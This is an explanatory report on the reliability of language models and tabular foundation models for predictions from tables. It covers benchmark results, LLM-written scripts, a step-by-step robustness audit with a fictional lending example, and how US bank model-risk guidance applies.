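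Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested another kind of consistency. They had each model predict a wine's quality without knowing its colour, then predict it again for the same wine as a red and as a white. They averaged the last two predictions, weighting them by the model's own probabilities for the colour. Under the true distribution, this average equals the first prediction. Every model failed this kind of test on every data set. The failures prove that the predictions differ from the truth, but they are weaker evidence of faulty reasoning, because the first prediction used a training table without the colour column, and even an ideal Bayesian can answer differently when given different data.

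### Standing against boosted trees

The usual benchmark for these models is the leaderboard introduced by *TabArena* (2025), which now compares methods on 51 real tables. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1000. A method that leads another by 400 points wins about ten comparisons for every one it loses. When the leaderboard started in June 2025, boosted trees such as LightGBM were still strong contenders. That November, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported that its own model substantially outperformed tuned trees.

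The gap has since grown. The *LimiX-2* report, from September 2026, gives these ratings:

| Method | Settings | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Default | 1963 |
| LightGBM | Tuned, several versions combined | 1405 |
| CatBoost | Tuned, several versions combined | 1395 |
| XGBoost | Tuned, several versions combined | 1353 |
| Mitra | Default | 1315 |
| TabPFNv2 | Default | 1245 |
| XGBoost | Default | 1205 |
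| LightGBM | Default | 1180 |

LimiX-2's lead over the best boosted trees corresponds to about 25 wins for each loss. By 16 November, an updated LimiX-2 had reached a score of 1998, ahead of Kumo-Tabular at 1971. No boosted-tree method was among the top twelve of 109 entries. TabPFNv2 now ranks below tuned trees, perhaps partly because it can't handle the largest tables. When a method fails on a table, the leaderboard gives it the random forest's score.

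Mitra was about as accurate as TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 on the 49 tables used by Biloš and colleagues, so its rating may not mean that exact invariance reduces accuracy. Their study covered only versions earlier than Mitra-v2, which has a rating of 1768.

Contamination is less of a worry with these models than with language models. LimiX-2 and the two Seldon models on the leaderboard trained only on artificial tables, so they can't have memorised the answers. Developers can still adjust a design until it does well on these 51 tables, so results on other tables are useful. In *TabBioMed* (2026), foundation models were among the five best methods on 88 of 94 biomedical tables. According to *FTFM* (2026), part of these models' reported accuracy comes from averaging several passes, so turning this off to save time will probably make results worse.

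Boosted trees still do better on some data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 tables and found that tuned conventional methods performed best when tables were very large or when rows came in groups, such as several visits by each patient. The foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

A tabular foundation model is still a black box. Seldon-Mini, the smallest of its family, has 27 million weights. An analyst can download and rerun it, but can't read a formula from it.

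### Having a language model write the code

A script written by a language model can produce a model that people can read. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) calls this use of a language model "orchestration" because the computation takes place outside the language model.

The benefit is clearest in simple tasks. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models tables of emergency visits to New York hospitals, with 5 to 25 rows and as many columns, and asked how many rows met several conditions. They compared direct answers, step-by-step reasoning, and Python code that the researchers then ran.

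| Model | Direct answer correct | Step-by-step answer correct | Code replies in an unusable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 77% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 86% | 98% |

When they wrote code, GPT-4o and the Qwen models were almost always right. Three small and mid-sized models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning gave unusable replies in 34% to 50% of code runs, mostly because they broke the required format. Users can see these failures, but a wrong count looks the same as a correct one.

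The study tested old models on counting and filtering, not prediction. It included only 50 code runs per model, so a nearly perfect score is compatible with a true rate of around 90%. Still, the result is relevant to data fitting, because even averaging a column requires using every row. GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest, while a script handles 25 rows as reliably as five.

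*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* applies the idea to prediction. Its system, CLIPPER, shows a language model up to 100 example rows and asks for one rule, written as a short Python function. To predict whether a Portland house sells for more than $350,000, the rule might be:

```
def covers(x):
    return x["living_area"] > 2000 and x["bedrooms"] >= 3
```

An ordinary program then checks the rule on all $n$ training rows. If the rows it covers include a share $p$ of positive cases and a share $q$ of negative ones, measured by weight, the rule scores

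$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p + \epsilon}{q + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{2n}$$

On the four Portland houses, this rule covers both expensive ones and neither of the others, so $p$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.80. The program then reduces the weight of rows that the rule got right, increases the weight of any it got wrong, and requests another rule. The final prediction doesn't use the language model. The program sums the scores of all the rules that cover a row, adds a constant, and predicts "yes" if the total is positive.

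With 250 training rows, CLIPPER's average error on eight public tables was 22.7%. Replacing all the names and category labels with meaningless codes raised it to 23.8%. Some of these tables are old and widely copied, so the increase could reflect the loss of memorised information as well as general knowledge. This 1.1-point effect is far smaller than the 20-point average drop that Qiu and colleagues found when models had no examples. CLIPPER can learn from its labelled rows, and it discards rules that don't fit them.

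The advantage over conventional rule learning also disappeared with more data. On seven of the tables, a version of CLIPPER that could check draft rules against the data had an error of 24.8% with 100 rows, compared with 26.2% for a conventional search. With 2,000 rows, the conventional search had the lower error, at 21.3% compared with 22.2%.

### What the script repairs and what it moves elsewhere

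Once the script exists, an analyst can read, test and save the fitted model. A script that fits a linear regression will predict 521 for the fifth Portland house however the rows are arranged, because row order doesn't affect least squares. Changing a column name will usually stop the script with an error message instead of silently altering the predictions.

The language model's sensitivity can still affect which script it writes. CLIPPER uses the model's default randomness settings, so repeating a run with the same seed may produce different rules. Results also depend on the tool. General-purpose coding agents given the same task with 250 rows had average errors ranging from 22.9% to 28.1%. But this variation arises before anyone uses the predictions, and the analyst can compare scripts on held-out rows and keep one.

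Testing on held-out rows can miss *data leakage*, in which a model uses information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. One of the eight tables records whether bank customers accepted an offer made by telephone, along with the length of the call, which nobody knows before the call is made. The researchers removed that column by hand, along with customer identifiers and existing risk scores in other tables. A coding agent might leave such a column in, and accuracy on the test rows would then look excellent because those rows include the column too.

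Cleaning errors are similar. If a script reads "2,104" as text and drops the row, it will fit the model to fewer houses without any warning. If it drops the same kind of row from the test data, the problem won't show up in the test. Someone has to check how many rows remain and what each column means. These checks are an ordinary part of data analysis, but with a script, a second person can review the work line by line.

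An analyst can combine the two alternatives by having a language model write a script that calls a tabular foundation model. Seldon has the same commands as common Python libraries, so switching from a random forest takes very little code. The predictions then come from a black box, but the analyst can still inspect the data preparation.

### Where direct prediction still has a claim

Direct prediction is most useful when there are few or no labelled rows. With five example rows and meaningful column names, the language models tested by Ma and colleagues predicted much better than the best competing methods in a comparison that included TabPFN. Rezaee also concludes that language models are competitive when examples are extremely scarce. Neither a regression nor a tabular foundation model can make a prediction without labelled rows.

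Even then, the language model can write its knowledge into a script. Qiu and colleagues obtained useful rules from the column names alone, and a written rule is easier to check than a prediction alone. The case for direct prediction is stronger when the knowledge is hard to express as a rule, or when much of the evidence is in free text, as when DeepSeek-R1 predicted hospital deaths from clinical notes. A language model could instead turn the notes into columns, but only if someone already knows which details matter.

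This advantage may not last long. A lender entering a new market might reasonably ask a language model about its first few applicants. By the time the lender has 100 repaid or defaulted loans, other methods will probably do about as well, as they did with 100 rows in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

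## How to run a robustness audit before relying on predictions

A lender with only a handful of past loans in a new market may still have good reason to let a language model predict directly. The lender can't judge from published results how steady the predictions will be on its own table, because sensitivity has varied so much between models, tables and prompts. It can measure this with a *robustness audit*, in which an analyst makes planned changes to the data, measures their effect on the predictions, and checks the results against planned pass marks before anyone relies on the predictions. The analyst can run much of the audit on rows whose outcomes are not yet known.

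### Testing without the right answers

Software testers often have to check programs whose correct output they don't know. In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed *metamorphic testing*, which compares a program's outputs with one another. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for a number and its negative, and a tester can check this without knowing the square. A rule like this, which states how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way, is a *metamorphic relation*. Invariance to row order is another, because $f(\pi D, x) = f(D, x)$ must hold whatever the house is worth. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used the method.

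In conventional classifiers, a broken relation can expose a bug. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) tested a support vector machine, a standard classifier, using relations derived from the method's formula. Reordering the columns or the training rows must not change any score, so if a score changes, the code is wrong.

*Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (2019) lists similar relations for nearest-neighbour classifiers. One is that rescaling some of the columns changes no prediction, which holds for these classifiers only if the columns are then put on a common scale. An auditor therefore has to know which relations a method guarantees. A language model guarantees none of them, so a violation shows how the model behaves but doesn't identify a line of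 code to correct.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest test of this kind on language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks, such as answering questions and judging whether a review is positive. They ran 561,267 tests of 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of tests, but this varied from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

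The researchers read more than 900 of these failures and judged 62% to be genuine. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed the text more than intended. For example, one edit misspelt "capital" as "apitpul", but the test still required the same answer. Other false alarms came from comparing answers. The software did not always recognise "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent, and some questions had two right answers, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I.

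Similar mistakes can happen with tables. An analyst might shuffle rows that were in order of sale when the table has no date column, convert areas to square metres but leave "square feet" in the heading, or count "£310,000" and "310000" as different predictions. Dong and colleagues found that about 1% of the questions in their benchmarks depended on the order of the table, for instance by asking about the first row. Tables are still easier to test than prose, because a script can reorder rows exactly and subtracting two prices requires no judgement about meaning. False alarms should therefore be much rarer than the 38% that Cho and colleagues found.

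A relation can also be too strict or too lenient, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, point out in a survey of 93 studies. Exact equality is too strict for a service that gives slightly different answers to the same prompt. An audit therefore needs a tolerance $\tau$:

$$|f(\pi D, x) - f(D, x)| \leq \tau$$

### Before the first altered prompt

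The analyst first fixes everything the audit is not meant to vary. Zheng and colleagues recommend recording the model version, service settings, prompt template and rules for choosing tokens. For a table, the record should also include the example rows, their order and the random seeds used for shuffling. When Zhang and colleagues tested irrelevant text, even ten made-up tokens in front of a question caused noticeable instability, so the prompt's wording has to be final before the audit begins. If the prompt changes afterward, the audit's results no longer apply to it.

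The analyst should next set a tolerance, the largest change in a prediction they will accept, based on the decision that the prediction will inform. A change of £500 rarely matters to an estate agent who rounds asking prices to the nearest £5,000, but it can matter a great deal to an applicant near the cut-off below which a lender refuses every loan. The analyst should write the tolerance down before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever change occurred.

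The third step is to score the original prompt and the baselines on held-out rows with known outcomes. For home prices, sensible baselines are the mean, the average of similar homes, and a linear regression fitted to the same example rows. If the language model doesn't beat them, the audit can stop. The held-out rows should be newer than the model, and the analyst should not have used them to write the prompt.

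### Measuring the noise floor

The analyst then reruns the original prompts unchanged. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences between identical runs mainly to the load on the server, whereas Liu and colleagues attributed them to ties between tokens. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The noise floor may therefore differ between quiet and busy hours. It is best to spread the reruns over several days and mix them with the altered prompts.

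The noise floor also varies between models and between rows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and the number and type of processors affected reasoning models especially strongly, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. Rows on which the model is nearly undecided are therefore likely to be the noisiest, so the analyst should compare each row with its own rerun.

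Prompt caching can distort the comparison between reruns and shuffled prompts. A server may save its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), requests sent one at a time with caching off gave the same tokens every time, but cached and uncached versions of a request could diverge. A rerun can use the cache, but a prompt with shuffled examples can't, so the noise floor may be too low and the audit may wrongly attribute the effect of caching to shuffling. The simplest solution is to turn caching off for the whole audit, or to use it in both the reruns and the final application and accept some uncertainty about what caused any difference.

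### The changes, in order

The basic measure is the one from the Minnesota rerun test, the gap between a row's original prediction $f(x_i)$ and its prediction after a change, $f'(x_i)$:

$$c_i = |f'(x_i) - f(x_i)|$$

Three summaries are useful: the mean of $c_i$ over all rows, its mean over the worst tenth of rows, and the share of rows where the change reverses the decision. The second is similar to worst-tail degradation, but it counts movement in either direction and so can be computed without known outcomes. For class targets, the share of changed labels replaces the mean.

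| Change | Expected result | Main measure | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the example rows | No change beyond the noise floor | All three summaries | An arbitrary order affects the predictions |
| Shuffle the columns, in the same way for every row | No change beyond the noise floor | All three summaries | The layout of the spreadsheet affects the predictions |
| Switch format, for example to JSON | No change beyond the noise floor | All three summaries | The audit covers one format only |
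| Replace names with neutral codes | Some loss of accuracy is legitimate | Average error, compared with the baselines | The model needs the names, or is unstable |
| Convert units and headings together | No change beyond rounding | Mean change, worst tenth | The model responds to the digits more than to the quantity |
| Round the inputs | No more change than the lost digits explain | Mean change | The length of the numbers affects the predictions |
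| Combine several changes | No change beyond the noise floor | All three summaries | Effects build up when changes occur together |
| Corrupt an informative column | Average error rises | Average error | The model makes little use of that column |

These eight changes are in line with Terragni's advice to start with five to ten relations.

One shuffle is not enough, because a single new order might happen to affect the predictions in much the same way as the old one. If the analyst uses the same new order for all the test rows, it might also push every prediction up together. Giving each test row its own random order avoids this. Five shuffles per row also let the analyst measure the worst tenth without counting bad luck as instability. In one analysis, Zhang and colleagues picked the worst cases using some runs and measured them using others. With five shuffles, the analyst can use two to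 pick the worst cases and three to measure them.

The renaming test needs at least three sets of neutral codes so that the comparisons described alongside the tests on real tables can narrow down the cause of any drop in performance.

The combined change should resemble one that could happen in practice, such as a new data export with a different row order, column order and file format. Combined effects were unpredictable in the Minnesota experiment, so adding up the results of separate tests can't replace testing the changes together.

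For classification, it is also worth swapping the class labels throughout. If "approve" becomes "B" and "refuse" becomes "A" in every example, the predictions should swap too. This works best with labels that are already neutral codes.

### Changes that should alter the prediction

A model that always gives the same prediction passes every invariance test, so an audit also needs edits that must change the prediction. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* uses both kinds on word problems, calling them "must-hold" and "must-change" edits. A must-hold edit adds a redundant sentence, while a must-change edit might reverse a comparison or scale a quantity. Must-hold edits alone can't catch a model that repeats a memorised result even when a condition has changed.

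For tables, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose adding random noise to the numeric columns in increasing amounts and checking that accuracy falls. If a column has variance $\sigma_j^2$, the noise has variance

$$10^{-S/10}\,\sigma_j^2$$

where $S$ is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 decibels, the noise has a tenth of the column's standard deviation, and at 0 decibels it varies as much as the column does. After several repetitions at each level, a straight line relates the score $P$ to the amount of noise $n$:

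$$P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n + \epsilon$$

The table counts as sensitive if $\beta_1$ is significantly below zero.

The researchers tested GPT-5-mini with 20 example rows and five repetitions per noise level. Performance fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tables and 5 of 21 regression tables. When they corrupted the words in four text collections, accuracy fell on all four.

The 49 may even be an overcount. A table counted if it responded to either of two kinds of noise, one independent for each column and one that followed the correlations between columns. Seventeen of the 49 responded to only one kind, and some of those may have done so by chance. On the other hand, five repetitions can miss a small decline, and noise can't lower the accuracy of a model that was only guessing. The sensitive tables had a median accuracy of 69% on clean data, compared with 62% for the others,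 but that gap could also be due to chance.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that where noise had no effect on accuracy, the model may have relied on memorised associations or other shortcuts. Memorised rows seem unlikely to explain this, because noisy rows would no longer match the remembered text. Iris, which GPT-4 could recite, was among the tables where accuracy fell fastest as noise increased. On a table of brain recordings, the slope of accuracy was zero to four decimal places for both kinds of noise. That would fit a model giving nearly every row the same class, which is a simpler failure than memorisation.

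The protocol changes only numeric columns, and its results come from one model, but it is still a useful check. An audit can use a simpler version. The analyst takes the column that matters most to the baseline regression and shuffles its values among the test rows, so that each house receives a realistic living area that belongs to another house. The regression's error will rise, and the language model's error should rise by a broadly similar amount. If it doesn't, a related column such as the number of bedrooms may be supplying similar information, so the next step is to corrupt both.

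Another useful check is to scramble the prices in the example rows. If predictions barely change, the model is hardly using the examples. That may be acceptable when the model has only five examples and informative column names, but the user should know that the predictions come from general knowledge rather than local sales.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are fictional. A lender wants to use a language model to value homes. Each prompt contains 30 past sales and one new home, and the lender will send a surveyor whenever the predicted price is below £300,000. On 200 held-out sales, the model's average error is £31,000, compared with £36,000 for a linear regression on the same 30 sales and £80,000 for predicting the mean.

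The lender sets three pass marks for irrelevant changes. The mean change per row must be no more than £2,000, the worst tenth of rows must change by no more than £5,000 on average, and the lender must be 95% confident that no more than 2% of decisions would reverse. The results are:

| Run | Average error | Mean change | Worst tenth | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £31,000 | – | – | – |
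| Rerun | £31,000 | £900 | £2,300 | 1 of 200 |
| Rows shuffled | £31,200 | £4,600 | £12,000 | 4 of 200 |
| JSON format | £31,100 | £1,000 | £2,600 | 1 of 200 |
| Neutral codes | £47,000 | – | – | – |

The rerun gave a noise floor of £900, less than half the permitted mean change. If it had been £3,000, none of the audit's other tests could have passed, and the lender would have had to find a steadier service or average several runs.

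**Format.** Switching to JSON moved predictions by an average of £1,000, only £100 more than the rerun did. Suppose the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of £1,000 across the rows. The average difference then has a standard error of $1000/\sqrt{200} \approx £71$, and its 95% interval runs from about −£40 to £240. This includes zero, so the lender can't tell whether the format has any effect. The effect could also be larger than £100, because independent changes add up as squares. A format effect of $\sqrt{1000^2 - 900^2} \approx £440$, independent of the noise, would produce the same figures. Either way, the mean and the worst tenth are well within the pass marks.

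The one reversed decision is less reassuring, although it may be due to noise. One reversal in 200 rows is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.35%, just over the limit. Zheng and colleagues describe a testing tool for AI agents that can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". The result here is inconclusive, so the lender needs to test more rows.

**Row order.** Shuffling the examples fails all three marks, even though it barely changed the average error. To find a remedy, the lender first works out how much a prediction varies from one ordering to the next. If predictions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, two of them differ on average by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\sigma$. A mean change of £4,600 therefore implies a standard deviation of about £4,080, and the rerun change of £900 implies one of about £800. Removing the rerun noise leaves

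$$\sqrt{4080^2 - 800^2} \approx £4{,}000$$

for row order alone. Averaging the predictions from 16 independent orderings reduces this to

$$\frac{4000}{\sqrt{16}} = £1{,}000$$

The orderings have to be independently random. Sixteen versions that each swap only two rows would give similar predictions, and averaging them would help much less.

To check the remedy, the lender runs 32 orderings for each home and compares the average of the first 16 with the average of the other 16. The mean change falls to about £1,150, the worst tenth to about £3,000, and no decision reverses. Averaging makes the predictions much steadier but hardly more accurate. If errors are bell-shaped, the squared-error formula in the theory section implies that the average error falls only from £31,000 to about £30,800.

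**Renaming.** Replacing the column headings with neutral codes raised the model's average error by £16,000. That increase alone is not a failure, because the headings are evidence the model can use. But it moved the model's error from £5,000 below the regression's to £11,000 above it. The model's whole advantage therefore depends on the headings, and a mislabelled column or an export with abbreviated headings could remove it. The lender should lock the headings, check them automatically before every run, and try more sets of codes to see whether the loss is consistent.

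Finally, the lender shuffles the living areas among the 200 homes. The language model's average error rises to £55,000 and the regression's to £60,000, so the language model does use the living-area column.

### How many rows, and how many tests

Two hundred rows are enough to measure an average change. With shuffled rows, the changes would have a standard deviation of about £3,500, so the mean of £4,600 is accurate to within about £490. Rare reversals need far more data. If the true share of reversals is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent rows is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for 200 rows gives

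$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

The lender's clean result after averaging is therefore compatible with up to 1.5% of decisions reversing, or 150 in every 10,000 homes. The number of rows needed for 95% confidence depends on the limit:

| Highest acceptable share of reversals | Rows needed with no reversals | Rows needed with one reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
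| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Independence also matters here, because 200 flats in five buildings provide less evidence than 200 unrelated homes. The same is true of 200 rows that all share the same shuffled examples.

The more tests an audit includes, the more likely it is to produce a false alarm. If ten changes have no effect and the lender tests each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Testing each at the 0.5% level lowers this to about 5%. The risk of approving a model that breaks a limit is easier to control. If the lender approves the model only when every test shows, with 95% confidence, that the change is within its limit, no further correction is necessary. A model that breaks a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and it needs to pass every test to be approved.

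If an analyst tries six formats and keeps the one with the most stable predictions, its apparent stability is probably partly luck. Choosing the format on one set of rows and running the audit on another corrects for this.

### What to do when a change fails

The first step is to rule out a false alarm by reading the altered prompts and rerunning the worst rows. Cho and colleagues reran their 99,099 failed tests until each had ten runs. Only 28% failed every time, and 62% failed at least six times. The researchers conclude that inconsistent results are not a major concern, which is reasonable for an average over thousands of tests. But 38% of the tests failed in no more than half of their runs, so one failed run is weak evidence that the model usually fails on that row.

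If the failure is real, users may be unable to find or fix its cause. Terragni notes that a failed test in ordinary software usually leads to a place in the code, whereas the cause in a language model may lie in billions of weights. Users can still change how they use the model, for example by averaging predictions over different orderings or sorting the rows by a fixed rule.

Disagreement between orderings helps identify predictions that need checking. If some of the 16 predictions for a home are above £300,000 and others below, the lender can send a surveyor instead of relying on the average. This limits the harm from unstable predictions and requires no extra model runs if the lender already uses several orderings.

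When the failures are large or numerous, switching to a script or a tabular foundation model is better. The replacement also needs an audit, though a shorter one. When Biloš and colleagues tried 20 random orders on each of 48 tables, the tabular model Mitra predicted the same class at least 99.5% of the time. When they relabelled the classes, only about 96% of its predictions stayed the same, and the largest shifts in probability averaged 18 to 20 percentage points.

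### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass the invariance tests and still be wrong. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests overall, so the tests missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. Finding such errors requires comparing the model's predictions with known outcomes.

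Passing the audit also does not show that the model is calibrated. If the lender also asks for ranges that should contain the true price 90% of the time, the lender has to count how often they do. Across 200 independent homes, a calibrated model's ranges would usually contain the true price for between 172 and 188 homes. A count of 120 would mean the ranges are far too narrow, even if they were identical in every rerun.

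The results also apply only to the conditions of the audit. A model that passed with 30 examples may fail with 300, or with homes in another city. Zhang and colleagues found that the length of irrelevant text affected which questions changed as well as how many. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 10,000 made-up tokens had a correlation of only 0.08. Stability with a short prompt is weak evidence of stability with a long one, so the lender should run the audit with prompts as long as those it will send in practice.

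### Cost and repeat audits

A full audit is cheap by the standards of lending. It might include the original run, two reruns, five row shuffles, five column shuffles, two other formats, three sets of codes, one change of units, one rounding, three combinations and three corrupted columns, for a total of 26 runs, or 5,200 prompts for 200 homes. At 1,500 tokens per prompt and an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the input costs about $16. Long reasoning could multiply the total cost several times. The remedy adds a continuing expense because every later prediction needs 16 orderings.

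An analyst with a small budget can start by testing the combined change. If predictions hardly move, the separate changes are probably harmless too, although two effects may occasionally cancel out. If predictions do move, the analyst can test each change separately to find the cause.

Terragni recommends rerunning the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes, and checking whether the failure rate drifts. Zheng and colleagues warn that suppliers can also change a commercial model or the software around it without full disclosure. To detect such changes, the lender can keep 50 of the audited homes and resend their original prompts every week. If the predictions differ from the stored ones by clearly more than the £900 noise floor, something has changed, and the lender should stop relying on the model until it passes a new audit.

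## Where the audit fits in validation and regulation

A lender whose predictions pass an audit knows that rearranging the data hardly moves them. The lender does not yet know whether borrowers will default about as often as the model predicts, or whether the model will still work next year. Banks deal with such questions through *model risk management*, and three US banking regulators describe its parts in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). For a bank that asks a language model how likely each loan applicant is to default, the audit contributes something to every part, but very unevenly:

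| Part | Question | What the audit contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Does the method suit the task? | Comparison with baselines, and evidence on whether arbitrary choices affect predictions |
| Testing | Does the model perform as intended? | Most of the audit belongs here |
| Outcomes analysis | Do predictions match what happened? | Only the score on held-out loans |
| Ongoing monitoring | Does the model still work as conditions change? | Stored prompts that reveal a changed model |
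| Effective challenge | Have independent experts looked for faults? | Results that they can check |
| Supplier controls | Does the bank understand a product it did not build? | Evidence that requires no access to the weights |

### The parts of model assurance

A validator can judge the conceptual soundness of a logistic regression by reading its formula and questioning each assumption, but a language model has no such formula. The regulators accept that studying a model's theory is not always practical, and they suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. The audit provides that comparison when it scores baselines on the same loans. When the bank lists past loans in an arbitrary order, it assumes the order doesn't matter, and the audit checks this assumption too. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor interpretability measure, because Claude's stated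 rules were often wrong in Garnelo and Czarnecki's test.

The regulators' examples of testing include trying a model on cases it has not seen, on cases from a later period, and under alternative assumptions. The examples do not include reordering or renaming, but a developer chooses the layout of a prompt just as they choose the columns in a regression, so comparing layouts is a natural extension of these tests.

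Outcomes analysis is slow for loans because a default may take a year or more to happen. Suppose the model gives 500 approved loans an average default probability of 2%, so the bank expects 10 defaults. If the predictions are right and the loans default independently, there is about a 5% chance of 16 or more defaults, and the bank might investigate the model only if it sees that many. But if the true rate is 3%, the bank will still see fewer than 16 defaults more than half the time, so it could wait a year and miss the error.

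Steady probabilities can still be wrong, so an audit is not a substitute for validation, although a bank may be tempted to treat it as one because it takes far less time.

Monitoring has a similar gap. Resending stored prompts every week can reveal a change in the supplier's model, but not a change in the borrowers. If a recession doubles the default rate, an unchanged model will return the same answers to the stored prompts. To detect the change in borrowers, the bank needs data on recent loans and their outcomes.

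The regulators define effective challenge as critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Someone other than the prompt writer should therefore set the tolerances and pick the changes to try, because the prompt writer has a reason to choose ones that are easy to pass.

The regulators consider it sound practice for a bank to validate a product it buys and to understand the product's design and development data, even though suppliers may keep their code, data and methods secret. An audit suits a hosted language model because it needs only prompts and answers, but it can't show what the model's training data contained, so contamination remains a separate question.

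### US guidance that leaves language models out

The Federal Reserve issued this guidance on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replacing guidance from 2011. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the new version is more flexible, defines a model more narrowly, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a new threshold. Banks can match their checks to a model's *materiality*, which depends on how much business relies on its output and for what purpose.

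The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A default probability is plainly a quantitative estimate, so a language model that produces one might seem to qualify. A footnote, however, excludes generative AI, along with agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), as "novel and rapidly evolving". Whether the guidance covers the bank's predictions therefore depends on how the bank obtains them:

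| Method | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A language model writes the probability | Outside the guidance |
| A language model writes a script that fits a logistic regression | The regression is inside, whoever wrote the code |
| A language model turns applicants' letters into a column for a regression | The regression is inside, and testing it includes checking that column |
| A tabular foundation model computes the probability | Probably inside, as non-generative AI |

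The exclusion thus applies to the method that gives a bank the least assurance that presentation won't matter. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers some models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, for example, returns probabilities instead of text, so a bank could argue that it is or isn't generative, but it was also sensitive to presentation.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models. The 1997 bulletin came closer to the bank's case.

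A bank's language model is still subject to supervision. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies let each bank use its own risk management to choose controls for tools excluded from the guidance. They say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk. Credit law also generally requires US lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and a language model's explanation may not match how it arrived at the probability.

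Commentators disagree about how large a gap this leaves. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that fitted language models badly, but that failing to replace it is dangerous. Its author expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test and challenge generative AI. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged the 2011 guidance to be in effect a rule. Harker (2026) is less concerned, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

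In April, the regulators said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

### What bank examiners have received since

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's examiners dated 4 November, was the first federal document to address the excluded systems directly. The term "super intelligence" comes from a recent executive order and covers everything that earlier law called artificial intelligence, including ordinary language models. The OCC lists credit decisions first among the uses the framework covers. It explains in a footnote that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April principles already apply to the rest.

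The framework does not bind banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But Schroeder (2026) reports in Reuters' *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such guidance closely. Banks also have an interest in preparing for their examiners' questions.

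Under the framework, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", with adjustments for the consequences of an error, the rate of change, non-determinism, and reliance on models that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

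A robustness audit fits these points closely. Its noise floor measures non-determinism, and its counts of reversed decisions and averages over the worst tenth of rows expose harm that average error can hide. Morrison Foerster also lists documenting a system's purpose again after a material change, which is a sensible time to repeat the audit. However, none of this requires a shuffling test, and a bank could satisfy an examiner with other tests.

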